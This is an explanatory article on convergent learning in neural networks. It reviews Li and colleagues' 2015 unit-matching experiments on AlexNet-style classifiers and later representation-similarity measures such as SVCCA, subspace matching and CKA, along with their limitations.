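# Convergent learning: do different neural networks learn the same representations?

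## What would it mean for two networks to learn the same representation?

Convergent learning is the degree to which separately trained neural networks end up with the same internal features. A feature is a property of the input that part of a network has learned to respond to, such as an edge at a certain angle or a human face. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) named the phenomenon in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

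The four networks' similar scores don't show whether they learned the same features or four different sets that perform equally well. The answer depends partly on what counts as "the same". Li and colleagues paired single units and found a partial correspondence, and later researchers who used looser definitions have often found more.

### Layers, units and activation vectors

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a fully connected layer, a unit is one neuron. In a convolutional layer, which many image classifiers use, a unit is one channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image.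 The first layer of the 2015 networks had 96 channels, each producing a grid of 55 by 55 values per image.

To see what a unit responds to, a researcher can run a fixed set of inputs through the network and record the unit's output for each one. This list of outputs is the unit's activation vector. (For a channel, the list includes an output for each position in each image.) The activation vectors of a whole layer form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the layer's representation as this table. Comparing two networks then means comparing their tables for the same inputs in the same order. The comparison does not include the weights.

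### Why weights do not line up

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The seed is the random number that determines the starting weights and, in some studies, the order of the training data. Different seeds lead to different final weights. Modern networks usually have more weights than their task requires, so many settings of the weights perform about equally well, and some compute exactly the same function.

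The simplest case is a change of order. Suppose the first unit of a layer detects vertical edges and the second detects horizontal ones. Swap the two units along with their incoming weights, then swap their outgoing weights to match, and the network's output stays the same for every input. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write out the algebra for a network with one hidden layer:

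f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

W₁ holds the incoming weights of the hidden units, W₂ holds their outgoing weights, and η is the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, a square table of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and column. Multiplying by P reorders the units, and multiplying by its transpose Pᵀ puts them back. Now replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Because η treats every unit alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it:

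W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

This is permutation symmetry. A layer of 96 units has 96! possible orderings, roughly 10¹⁵⁰, and all of them give the same function. As Bürgin and colleagues explain, the usual random starting weights make every ordering equally likely, and reordering the units at the start of training reorders them in the same way at the end. Even if two runs learned identical features, those features would almost certainly be in different positions, so comparing the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other is pointless.

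A unit in a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing the network's function, for example by doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, which is why Li and colleagues used it to compare units.

### Reordering, rotation and linear maps

Suppose X and Y are the tables of activations from layers of two networks, and the layers have equally many units. The strictest definition of "same" that allows for permutation symmetry is Y = XP, where P is a permutation matrix. Every activation vector in the first network then reappears in the second, possibly in a different column. This preserves what neuroscientists call tuning, the pattern of a single neuron's responses across stimuli. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, start from the classic example, Hubel and Wiesel's discovery that neurons in a cat's primary visual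 cortex respond selectively to edges at particular orientations. If two networks are the same up to reordering, a vertical-edge unit in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

A looser definition allows Y = XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. If each input is a point in a space with one axis per unit, an orthogonal matrix turns the whole cloud of points rigidly about the origin, possibly with a mirror flip. This transformation, usually called a "rotation" even when it includes a flip, preserves all distances and angles between inputs but changes what the individual axes measure. Khosla and Williams describe the relation between tuning and geometry as one-way, because the tuning of the units determines the geometry of the cloud, but many different sets of tunings produce the same geometry.

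There is some reason to expect networks' representations to differ by rotations. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that rotations aligned the layers of independently trained convolutional networks well. It explains this for the last hidden layer, which only has to represent the inputs in a form the output weights can decode. Any rotation of that layer works equally well, because the output weights can rotate to match.

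The most permissive of these definitions is Y = XA, where A is any invertible matrix. Such a map can stretch and shear the cloud of points, so it need not preserve distances or angles. It does preserve linearly readable information, so any quantity that is a weighted sum of units in one layer is also a weighted sum of units in the other. One argument for this definition is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums. If the activations change from X to XA, the next layer's weights can change from W to A⁻¹W, and the product is still XW.

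In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept the algebra but reject the definition, because training is sensitive to scale. Even in the linear case, gradient descent makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so a stretched layer would train differently. They also observe that networks trained from different seeds tend to agree in their directions of largest variance, and therefore in the distances between inputs. A definition that ignores stretching would miss this agreement, giving the same score to two networks that share only their highest-variance directions as to two that share only their lowest-variance ones.

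The definitions are nested, because every reordering is a rotation and every rotation is an invertible linear map. Two layers that pass a strict test therefore also pass the looser ones, but layers that pass a loose test can fail a stricter one badly, even with only two units.

### A worked example

Take a layer in network A with two units, a₁ and a₂, whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The corresponding layer in network B has these units:

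b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

The units of B are also uncorrelated and have the same variance as those of A, so nothing would look odd in B alone. The correlation between a₁ and b₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so is that of a₁ with b₂ and of a₂ with b₁. The correlation between a₂ and b₂ is −0.71. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ therefore gives a total correlation of zero. The best pairing matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, which gives a total of 1.41, or an average of 0.71 per pair. Even then, each unit explains only half of its partner's variance, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation.

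Yet the two layers carry exactly the same information in the same arrangement. Adding b₁ and b₂ and dividing by √2 gives a₁, and subtracting b₂ from b₁ and dividing by √2 gives a₂. Geometrically, B is A after a 45-degree rotation and a flip of one axis.

A third network, C, with units b₁ and b₂/10, shows what the loosest definition permits. The table covers two inputs, one that activates only a₁ and one that activates only a₂.

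| Network | First input | Second input | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| B | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |
| C | (0.71, 0.07) | (0.71, −0.07) | 0.14 |

The rotation from A to B doesn't change the distance between the two inputs. In C they are ten times closer together, but weighted sums of C's units still recover a₁ and a₂ perfectly.

The mismatch gets worse as more units are mixed. If each unit of B mixes n uncorrelated units of A with weights of equal size, no pair correlates above 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.1 for a hundred. A test that pairs single units can therefore score close to zero on two layers that are perfect rotations of each other.

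### Local and distributed codes

How much this matters in practice depends on how networks store features. In a local code, a single unit represents a feature. In a distributed code, a feature is a pattern across several units, so one unit may mean little in isolation. Li and colleagues distinguish two degrees of distributed code. In a fully distributed code, the units matter only as axes that together span a large subspace (all the activation vectors that are weighted sums of those axes). In a slightly distributed code, small groups of units each span a small subspace.

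These codes should give different results under matching, which pairs the units of two networks one to one to maximise total correlation. If both networks learn the same features in a local code, nearly every unit should have a partner with a correlation close to 1. Under a fully distributed code, most pairs should correlate weakly, and predicting a unit in one network should require a weighted sum of many units in the other. Under a slightly distributed code, matching should also do poorly, but a handful of units should be enough for a good prediction. Li and colleagues concluded that the first two layers of their networks mix local and slightly distributed codes.

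A unit in one network may lack a close match in a second network because the second network spreads the feature over several units, or because it never learned the feature. Distinguishing these cases requires testing whether any weighted sum of the second network's units can predict the unmatched unit.

One possible reason a local code recurs, even though the next layer can undo any rotation, is that the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. This singles out the units' own axes. In the example above, b₂ is negative whenever a₂ exceeds a₁, and a ReLU unit cannot output a negative number, so Network B's layer could exist before a ReLU but not after one. A layer has a privileged basis when its individual units, and not only the space they span, carry meaning that recurs across networks.

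Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, formalize this intuition as a theorem. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, which appears in the next layer as a sudden change of slope. An invertible linear map, even with a constant shift, cannot remove the kink. So if two networks agree up to such a map both before the nonlinearity and at the next layer, their kinks must fall in the same places, and their units must match one to one, apart from scale.

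The theorem covers only units that the task uses, where inputs fall on both sides of the kink and the next layer gives the unit nonzero weight. If solving the task to a given accuracy requires at least m such units and the layer has d units, then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must match. For a task that needs only 20 units in a layer of 100, that is 20%. The theorem also assumes that the networks agree exactly at two adjacent layers. Real networks almost never do, but Yamins and Nayebi have a version for approximate agreement. Whether trained networks agree closely enough for that version to be useful has to be tested empirically.

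### Earlier comparisons and the motives for the 2015 study

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the question to John Locke, who wondered whether anyone could tell if two people experienced colours differently.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) also used colour as their test case in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, which replied to a philosophical objection. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a mental state lies in its position in a space of neural activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore countered that positions in two people's spaces are comparable only if the axes mean the same thing, which brings back the original problem of when two meanings are identical. Laakso and Cottrell answered that the spaces can be compared without identifying the axes, by measuring the distance between every pair of stimuli in each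 network and correlating the two lists of distances. This method treats representations as the same if they differ only by rotation and overall scale, and it works for layers of different sizes.

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five named colours. Among networks that differed only in their starting weights, the correlations all exceeded 0.87. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93. Part of this agreement comes from the task itself, because any network that succeeds at it has to separate the same five groups. In the second experiment, though, networks that received the light readings correlated at only about 0.3 with networks that received an arbitrary-looking serial number for each sample. They attributed this mostly to shorter training.

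In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) split two image classifiers and joined the first part of one to the second part of the other. Without any adjustment, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of ImageNet images, as expected from permutation symmetry. They then inserted a stitching layer, a set of linear filters trained to translate between the two parts. When both networks had been trained on ImageNet, the error fell to 43% for a join after the first convolutional layer and 50% for a join after the fifth, compared with 43% for the intact network. When the first part came from a network trained on photographs of places, the errors were 43% and 65%, so the later layers were more specific to their task.

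Lenc and Vedaldi trained the stitching layer on the correct labels, so its success shows that the second network can use the first network's representation after a linear adjustment, not whether single units correspond. Stitching is still in use, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) relates it mathematically to kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes the later index CKA.

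Li and colleagues had practical reasons for comparing networks at the level of single units. One was building ensembles, in which several networks pool their predictions. If separately trained networks learn different features, combining them should improve performance, and it might then be possible to compress the ensemble into a single model.

Li and colleagues also suggested that matching the units of different networks might help when averaging their weights. When many machines train copies of a model on separate shares of the data, they have to synchronise constantly, because averaging works poorly if it is done only now and then. Later work has largely supported the suggestion for pairs of networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that blending the weights of two independently trained networks typically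 raises the loss, most of all near the halfway point, and that reordering the units of one network first can greatly reduce or remove this rise. They found much less evidence that three or more networks could be averaged together using a single ordering for each, though in their experiments with three networks the rise in loss shrank as the layers grew wider.

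## What did the 2015 experiments find?

Li and colleagues based their four networks on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. AlexNet's designers had left out some connections between layers so that the network could run on two graphics processors, and this divided the channels into two groups. Li and colleagues restored the connections so that any grouping of units would come from training and not from the design. The new networks were almost as accurate as the original, which scored 59.3%.

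They then ran ImageNet's validation images, which play no part in training, through all four networks and recorded every unit's output. For a unit X in one network and a unit Y in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

corr(X, Y) = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

where μ is a unit's mean output, σ is its standard deviation and E is the average over all images. In convolutional layers the average also covers every position in the image, comparing the two channels at the same position each time. For conv1, with 96 channels per network, this gives a table of 9,216 correlations. For conv3 and conv4, with 384 channels each, it gives 147,456 per layer.

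### Semi-matching and matching

Besides one-to-one matching, which maximises total correlation, Li and colleagues used semi-matching, which gives each unit in one network its most correlated unit in the other and allows repeats. In this made-up example, the rows are units of network A and the columns are units of network B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
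| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Semi-matching takes the highest value in each row (0.95, 0.90 and 0.80), for a mean of 0.88. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. Matching can use B1 only once, and the best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a mean of 0.68. The mean is lower only because A2's correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.30.

In Li and colleagues' networks, too, the two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the matching was often much worse. They conjectured that networks use different numbers of units to represent the same subspace. If one network covers human faces with six units and another with five, one of the six is matched with an almost unrelated unit. A low correlation under matching therefore doesn't show that the other network lacks the feature.

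Semi-matching also has a weakness, because the result depends on which network comes first. Taking the highest value in each column of the example gives a mean of 0.68 and shows that B2 has no good partner in A, which the highest values in each row don't show. Li and colleagues report semi-matching only from Net1 to Net2.

Li and colleagues say they used the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm to find the best matching. On its own, that algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs when each link either exists or doesn't, and it ignores weights such as correlations. Maximising a total weight is the assignment problem, which is usually solved with the Hungarian algorithm. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, describe the 2015 matching in these terms. Whichever algorithm Li and colleagues ran, the choice can't have affected their averages much, because no matching can average higher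 than the semi-matching, and in their results the two averages are always less than 0.05 apart.

The technique is still in use. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) applies it within a single model, lining up the units of several similar layers so that the layers can share one set of weights.

### How many units have a counterpart?

The table below compares Net1 with Net2. The figures for units without a counterpart come from the paper, and the averages come from the code notebook that Li and colleagues released.

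| Layer | Channels | No counterpart correlated above 0.5 | Mean correlation, semi-matching | Mean correlation, matching | Same partner under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% |

Agreement falls from conv1 to conv4 and recovers a little in conv5. Li and colleagues write that the highest matches are in conv1 and conv5, with worse ones in between, but in their data conv2 and conv3 both match better than conv5. In the same paragraph they call conv1 and conv2 more convergent than the three later layers, which fits the data.

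The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because two units with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. Even so, only about 30 of the 384 units in conv4 reach it.

The correlations also vary widely around the averages. In conv1, the semi-matching correlations range from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Li and colleagues displayed the image patches that activated each unit most strongly to see what it responded to. The units in the best pairs were near-perfect counterparts, but in the worst pairs, no single unit in Net2 did the same job as the Net1 unit.

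Later researchers have found similar values in other architectures. Jordan and colleagues put the typical correlation between matched units at about 0.4 and calculated how this affects averaging the weights of two networks, one of the uses that Li and colleagues had in mind. If two units each have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ, their average has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.7 when ρ is 0.4. An averaged network therefore loses 30% of the variance in its first layer, and the loss grows with depth. In an averaged 35-layer network, the last layers gave nearly the same output for every input. Rescaling the units to restore their variance reduced the performance lost to averaging by 74% for two ResNet50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, so even partial matches can be useful.

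Correlation only captures straight-line relationships. As a check, Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much one unit's output reveals about the other's, whatever the shape of the relationship:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The mutual information sum runs over all pairs of output values a and b, and it is zero if the two units are independent. The paper estimated the probabilities from 60,000 sampled activations, sorted into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for outputs at or near zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same when mutual information replaced correlation. This is a limited test, because two units that correlate almost perfectly will also have high mutual information. Any relationship that correlation misses is more likely to be among the poorly matched units, and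 the paper gives no comparable count for those.

### Predicting one unit from several

To find out whether a weighted sum of several units could stand in for a missing counterpart, Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer that predicts each unit of Net2 from all the units in the same layer of Net1. They used LASSO, a method that minimises

squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

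The penalty pushes weights that contribute little to zero, so a larger λ forces the map to rely on fewer units. One-to-one matching is the extreme case, in which each predicted unit has a single nonzero weight. These are the prediction errors for different values of λ:

| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
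| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

The strongest penalty shrinks the map's weights to almost nothing, and the error is then close to 0.5 in every layer. A map that always guessed each unit's average would therefore have an error of roughly 0.5, and a map with an error of 0.25 explains about half the variance.

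In conv1 and conv2, the error at λ = 10⁻³ is almost as low as with no penalty, although most of the weights are zero. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a slightly stronger penalty, which gave an error of 0.235 with an average of 4.7 source units per predicted unit. For conv2 they kept 10⁻³, with an average of 2.5 source units. They concluded that small groups of units in each network span similar subspaces. Some of the groups are effectively smaller than their unit counts suggest. In their notebook, one conv1 unit depends on three source units with weights of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.008, so the third contributes very little.

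Predicting each unit from its matched partner alone would explain at least 44% of the variance in conv1 (0.66²) and 26% in conv2 (0.51²). The sparse maps, which can use several units, explain about 53% and 22%, so the extra units add at most a modest gain in conv1 and none in conv2. This may be partly because the penalty shrinks the weights that remain as well as removing the others.

From conv3 up, the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues did not know why, and suggested that either the representations were unique to each network or the training of the maps had gone wrong. Their matching results suggest that the training was at fault. A map with no penalty could predict each unit from its matched partner alone, so its error should be no higher than the partner would give. In conv4 the partners alone would give an error of about 0.44, but the map's error was 0.478.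 In conv5 the figures are 0.43 and 0.484. The maps' weights were evidently not the best possible, so their poor predictions are weak evidence that the networks' deeper layers differ.

### Clusters of units

Li and colleagues also looked for groups of units that correspond to each other, using two clustering methods.

Hierarchical clustering groups units using the weights of the sparse map. For conv1, it starts with all 192 units from the two networks and merges the two with the largest weight between them. It then treats the merged pair as a single item and repeats the process, using the average weight between members of different clusters, until all the units are in one cluster. The order of the merges forms a tree. Most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network, as expected if many units have a one-to-one match. Larger groups appeared higher up the tree, including two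 with four units from each network, which Li and colleagues interpret as shared four-dimensional subspaces.

Clustering alone doesn't show that the four units from one network can reproduce the four from the other. All eight can end up in the same cluster because each is related to some of the others. Li and colleagues did not measure how well one group of four could reproduce the other.

Spectral clustering starts from the correlations instead. It links any two units, from the same network or different ones, whose correlation is above a threshold, then looks for groups of units that are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest. The method computes L = D − W, where W is the matrix of link strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of each unit's total link strength. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each unit coordinates that place strongly linked units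 close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the units into k groups. Li and colleagues set k to 40 for conv1 and 100 for the other layers.

In conv1, the method grouped units from both networks that detect edges at the same angle, such as 45° or 135°. In conv2, one cluster contained four units from Net1 and three from Net2 that all responded to green objects. The conjecture about six units and five predicts this kind of uneven split. Another conv2 cluster had three units from each network that responded to red and magenta objects. Some clusters contained units from only one network. However, the angle and color labels come from looking at image patches. K-means also produces the requested number of groups whether or not the units fall into natural ones.

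### How well do the four conclusions hold up?

Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others inconsistently. The near-perfect pairs of units in the early layers support the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, because a unit with no single counterpart may still correspond to a group of units. Li and colleagues don't say how many of the unmatched units their sparse maps matched to a group. Calling a feature reliable or rare also requires counting how many networks learn it. They trained four networks, but nearly all their published comparisons of units are between Net1 and Net2.

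They also concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the specific units that span them. This is too strong as a general statement, since many conv1 units recur almost exactly. Yamins and Nayebi summarise the result more carefully, writing that independently trained networks can learn individually similar features as well as shared subspaces with different bases.

The claim that the networks use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes is meant to cover only the first two layers. It fits conv1, where many units match one to one and a few extra source units improve the predictions a little. In conv2, an average of 2.5 source units predicted no better than one, so there is little evidence of distributed codes in that layer.

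Within a layer, the most active units had average outputs ten to a hundred times those of the least active. Li and colleagues sorted each network's averages from highest to lowest and also concluded that they converge to "an almost identical distribution" across networks. The resulting curves mostly look alike, but they differ for the most active units. The most active conv2 unit averaged between 49 and 120, depending on the network, and the most active conv1 unit between 98 and 130. The paper's supplement more accurately describes the agreement as "rough".

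Networks with similar curves can still differ in which units are most active. The two most active conv1 units in Net1 respond to plain areas of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active in Net2 or Net3 do. In conv2, Net1's unit for horizontal lines was more than four times as active as similar units in Net2 and Net4. The curves' similar shape may be partly due to the photographs. Coarse patterns carry more energy than fine ones in natural images, so units that detect coarse patterns tend to have higher outputs in any network.

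### Missing comparisons

All four networks had the same architecture and training data. Li and colleagues listed other architectures and different subsets of the data as future work. They recorded average activations in the fully connected layers but published matching results only for the convolutional layers.

The experiments also had no baseline for how well units would match by chance or before training. Two units can correlate just because they receive the same images. For example, any two filters that respond to contrast will tend to be active on foliage and inactive on blank sky, even if their weights are random. Semi-matching makes this worse because it picks the highest of up to 384 correlations for each unit. But that selection can't explain why agreement falls with depth, because conv3 and conv4 have the most candidates and still match worse than conv1.

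As one baseline, Khosla and Williams later rotated the axes of a layer at random, and found that the original units of separately trained image classifiers line up better than rotated ones. Untrained networks can be a more demanding baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models using CKA, an index of how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, and found that untrained models averaged 0.86 and trained ones 0.61. Li and colleagues did not match the units of untrained networks, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.66 average in conv1 is due to learning.

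## How did later similarity measures change the answer?

Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper layers of their networks had learned different features or had spread the same features over different units. Comparing whole layers avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on which unit carries which feature. Jason Yosinski and John Hopcroft, who both worked on the 2015 study, later made such comparisons in separate groups and reached very different answers. Yosinski's group found that networks share a small set of important directions, while Hopcroft's found almost no similarity in most convolutional layers.

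### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer, Yosinski and colleagues (2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis in *SVCCA*. The method treats a layer as a subspace and looks for directions in it, each a weighted sum of units.

It starts by finding the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues regard the rest as mostly noise. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then searches for the weighted sum of the first layer's directions and the weighted sum of the second layer's directions that correlate most strongly. It goes on to the next best pair, which must be uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until the smaller set of directions runs out. The score is the average of the m correlations:

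ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_m) / m

To test how much the shared directions matter, Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted a fully connected layer of 512 units to its top SVCCA directions. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 units. Reaching similar accuracy by keeping random units, or the most active ones, took far more than 25 units. Even 100 well-chosen units were less accurate than 20 directions, which suggests that each direction is spread over at least five units on average.

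The directions the two networks share contain nearly all the information the classifier needs, and they do not line up with single units. A late layer needs few directions to separate ten classes, which helps explain why the number of shared directions is small.

The plain average gives minor directions as much weight as major ones. In 2018, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed projection-weighted CCA, which uses an average that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of a layer's activations.

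### Subspace matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, worked with Hopcroft on a stricter test. They looked for a group of units X in one network and a group Y in the other that can reproduce each other. The groups form an approximate match with tolerance ε if

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε|z_x| for every unit x in X, and
dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε|z_y| for every unit y in Y.

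Here z is a unit's activation vector, |z| is its length, and dist is the distance from z to the nearest weighted sum of the other group's activation vectors. When ε = 0, the two groups span the same subspace.

Two matches always combine into a larger match, so every pair of layers has a single largest one. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and discards any that the other layer's remaining units can't reproduce within the tolerance. It repeats this until there are none left to discard. The similarity of the layers is the share of units that remain.

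Wang and colleagues applied the test to VGG and ResNet image classifiers, two common convolutional designs, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where filters have few weights and their outputs occupy a low-dimensional space. It was also sometimes higher near the output, where two accurate networks must produce similar results. Even in those layers, Wang and colleagues found hardly any matches between single units or small groups of units.

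This seems to contradict the near-perfect pairs that Li and colleagues found in their first layer. Part of the explanation may be that the test is all or nothing. Suppose a unit's best reconstruction from the other network correlates with it at 0.9. If the unit's activations have a mean of zero, the distance between the two is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, of the length of the unit's activation vector, so the unit fails at any tolerance below 0.44. Discarding it shrinks the subspace available for reconstructing units in the other network, so those units may fail too. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really differ or subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

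### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues identified a different problem, which affects every index that stays the same under any invertible linear map of a layer's activations. Suppose 100 images are run through two layers of 100 units each. Unless some units are redundant, weighted sums of either layer's units can produce any list of 100 numbers. The two subspaces are then identical, so CCA gives a perfect score even if one network has random weights. Adding images solves the problem in principle, but some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the training set.

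Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. Let X and Y be the layers' tables of activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each unit's mean. XXᵀ has a row and a column for every input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations, which is large when the layer responds to them similarly. YYᵀ is the same kind of table for the other layer, and it has the same size even if the layers have different numbers of units.

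Multiplying the corresponding entries of these two tables and adding up the results gives a measure of agreement. It equals ‖YᵀX‖²_F, the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. Dividing by the size of each table puts the result between 0 and 1:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Rotating X by an orthogonal matrix Q doesn't change CKA, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Scaling the whole layer doesn't change it either, because the scale factor cancels, but stretching some directions more than others does. Take two uncorrelated units whose activation vectors both have length 1, and compare them with a copy in which the second unit is multiplied by 0.1. The numerator is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01 and the denominator is √2 × √1.0001, so CKA is 0.71. CCA gives 1, because it rescales every direction before comparing.

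Kornblith and colleagues tested the indexes on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their seeds. A good index should rate each layer of one network as most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. SVCCA was right at most 15.1% of the time, projection-weighted CCA 11.1% and plain CCA at most 10.6%, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine layers.

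The 99.3% is how often the right layer had the highest score, not how similar the layers were. CKA also doesn't always have such a lead. On Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the indexes did clearly better than guessing, and one form of CCA was among the two best.

### Criticisms of CKA

CKA weights each pair of directions by the variance they explain, so a few large directions can dominate it. In the example above, replacing the faint second unit with an equally faint but unrelated one lowers CKA only from 0.714 to 0.707, while the average CCA correlation drops from 1 to 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that large directions are the ones that recur across networks, though they say other weightings may suit some purposes better. In their own networks, the agreement covered far fewer directions than the layers had units. The second-to-last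 layer had 64 units, but the agreement there covered about ten directions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

The same weighting makes CKA sensitive to duplicate units. Suppose two networks detect the same two uncorrelated features, but one has ten identical units for the first feature and one unit for the second, while the other has the reverse. Their CKA is 0.20. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplication alone can push the score towards zero, and that removing duplicates and differences of scale before computing CKA restores a perfect score for networks that agree exactly.

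Low scores can also arise when a layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two networks compress the same n features into m units in unrelated random ways, their expected CKA is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 1,000 features and 100 units, that is roughly 0.1. In the paper's simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them. Random mixing is the worst case, because trained networks may mix their features in related ways. When Liu and colleagues recovered the separate features before comparing networks, agreement rose in pretrained vision and language models as well as in simulations.

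With too few inputs, CKA errs in the other direction. For two tables of unrelated random numbers, with N inputs and P₁ and P₂ units, an approximation given by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, simplifies to

CKA ≈ √(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1))

Standard CKA gives unrelated data a score of about 0.5 when there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units in each layer, and 0.99 when each layer has 100,000 units. The scores are inflated because standard CKA compares each input with itself. A debiased version leaves those comparisons out. When Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain scans, standard CKA stayed high even after they shuffled which scan belonged to which image, while the debiased version fell to zero.

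Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so even the debiased version has some bias. They study a closely related distance that does have an unbiased estimator. That estimator's error shrinks with more inputs and units, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are.

No statistical correction helps if the images make agreement easy. When a test set contains dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier will treat two dogs as more alike than a dog and a car. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports that this agreement on categories outweighs agreement on individual images, so CKA mostly measures whether both networks can do the task. Among the vision models it compares, those with the least capacity had the most similar representations. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the differences between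 broad categories and revealed disagreements between architectures. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA on varied images even if they arrange the images within each category quite differently.

### Three definitions tested on the same networks

Most of these studies each used only one kind of measure, which makes their results hard to compare. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, applied three kinds to the same layers. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 classifiers on ImageNet from different seeds. For each layer, they found the best one-to-one matching of units, the best rotation and the best linear map, and measured the correlation between the two networks' activations after each alignment. They took one value per channel, from the centre of the image, and found that a random position gave similar results.

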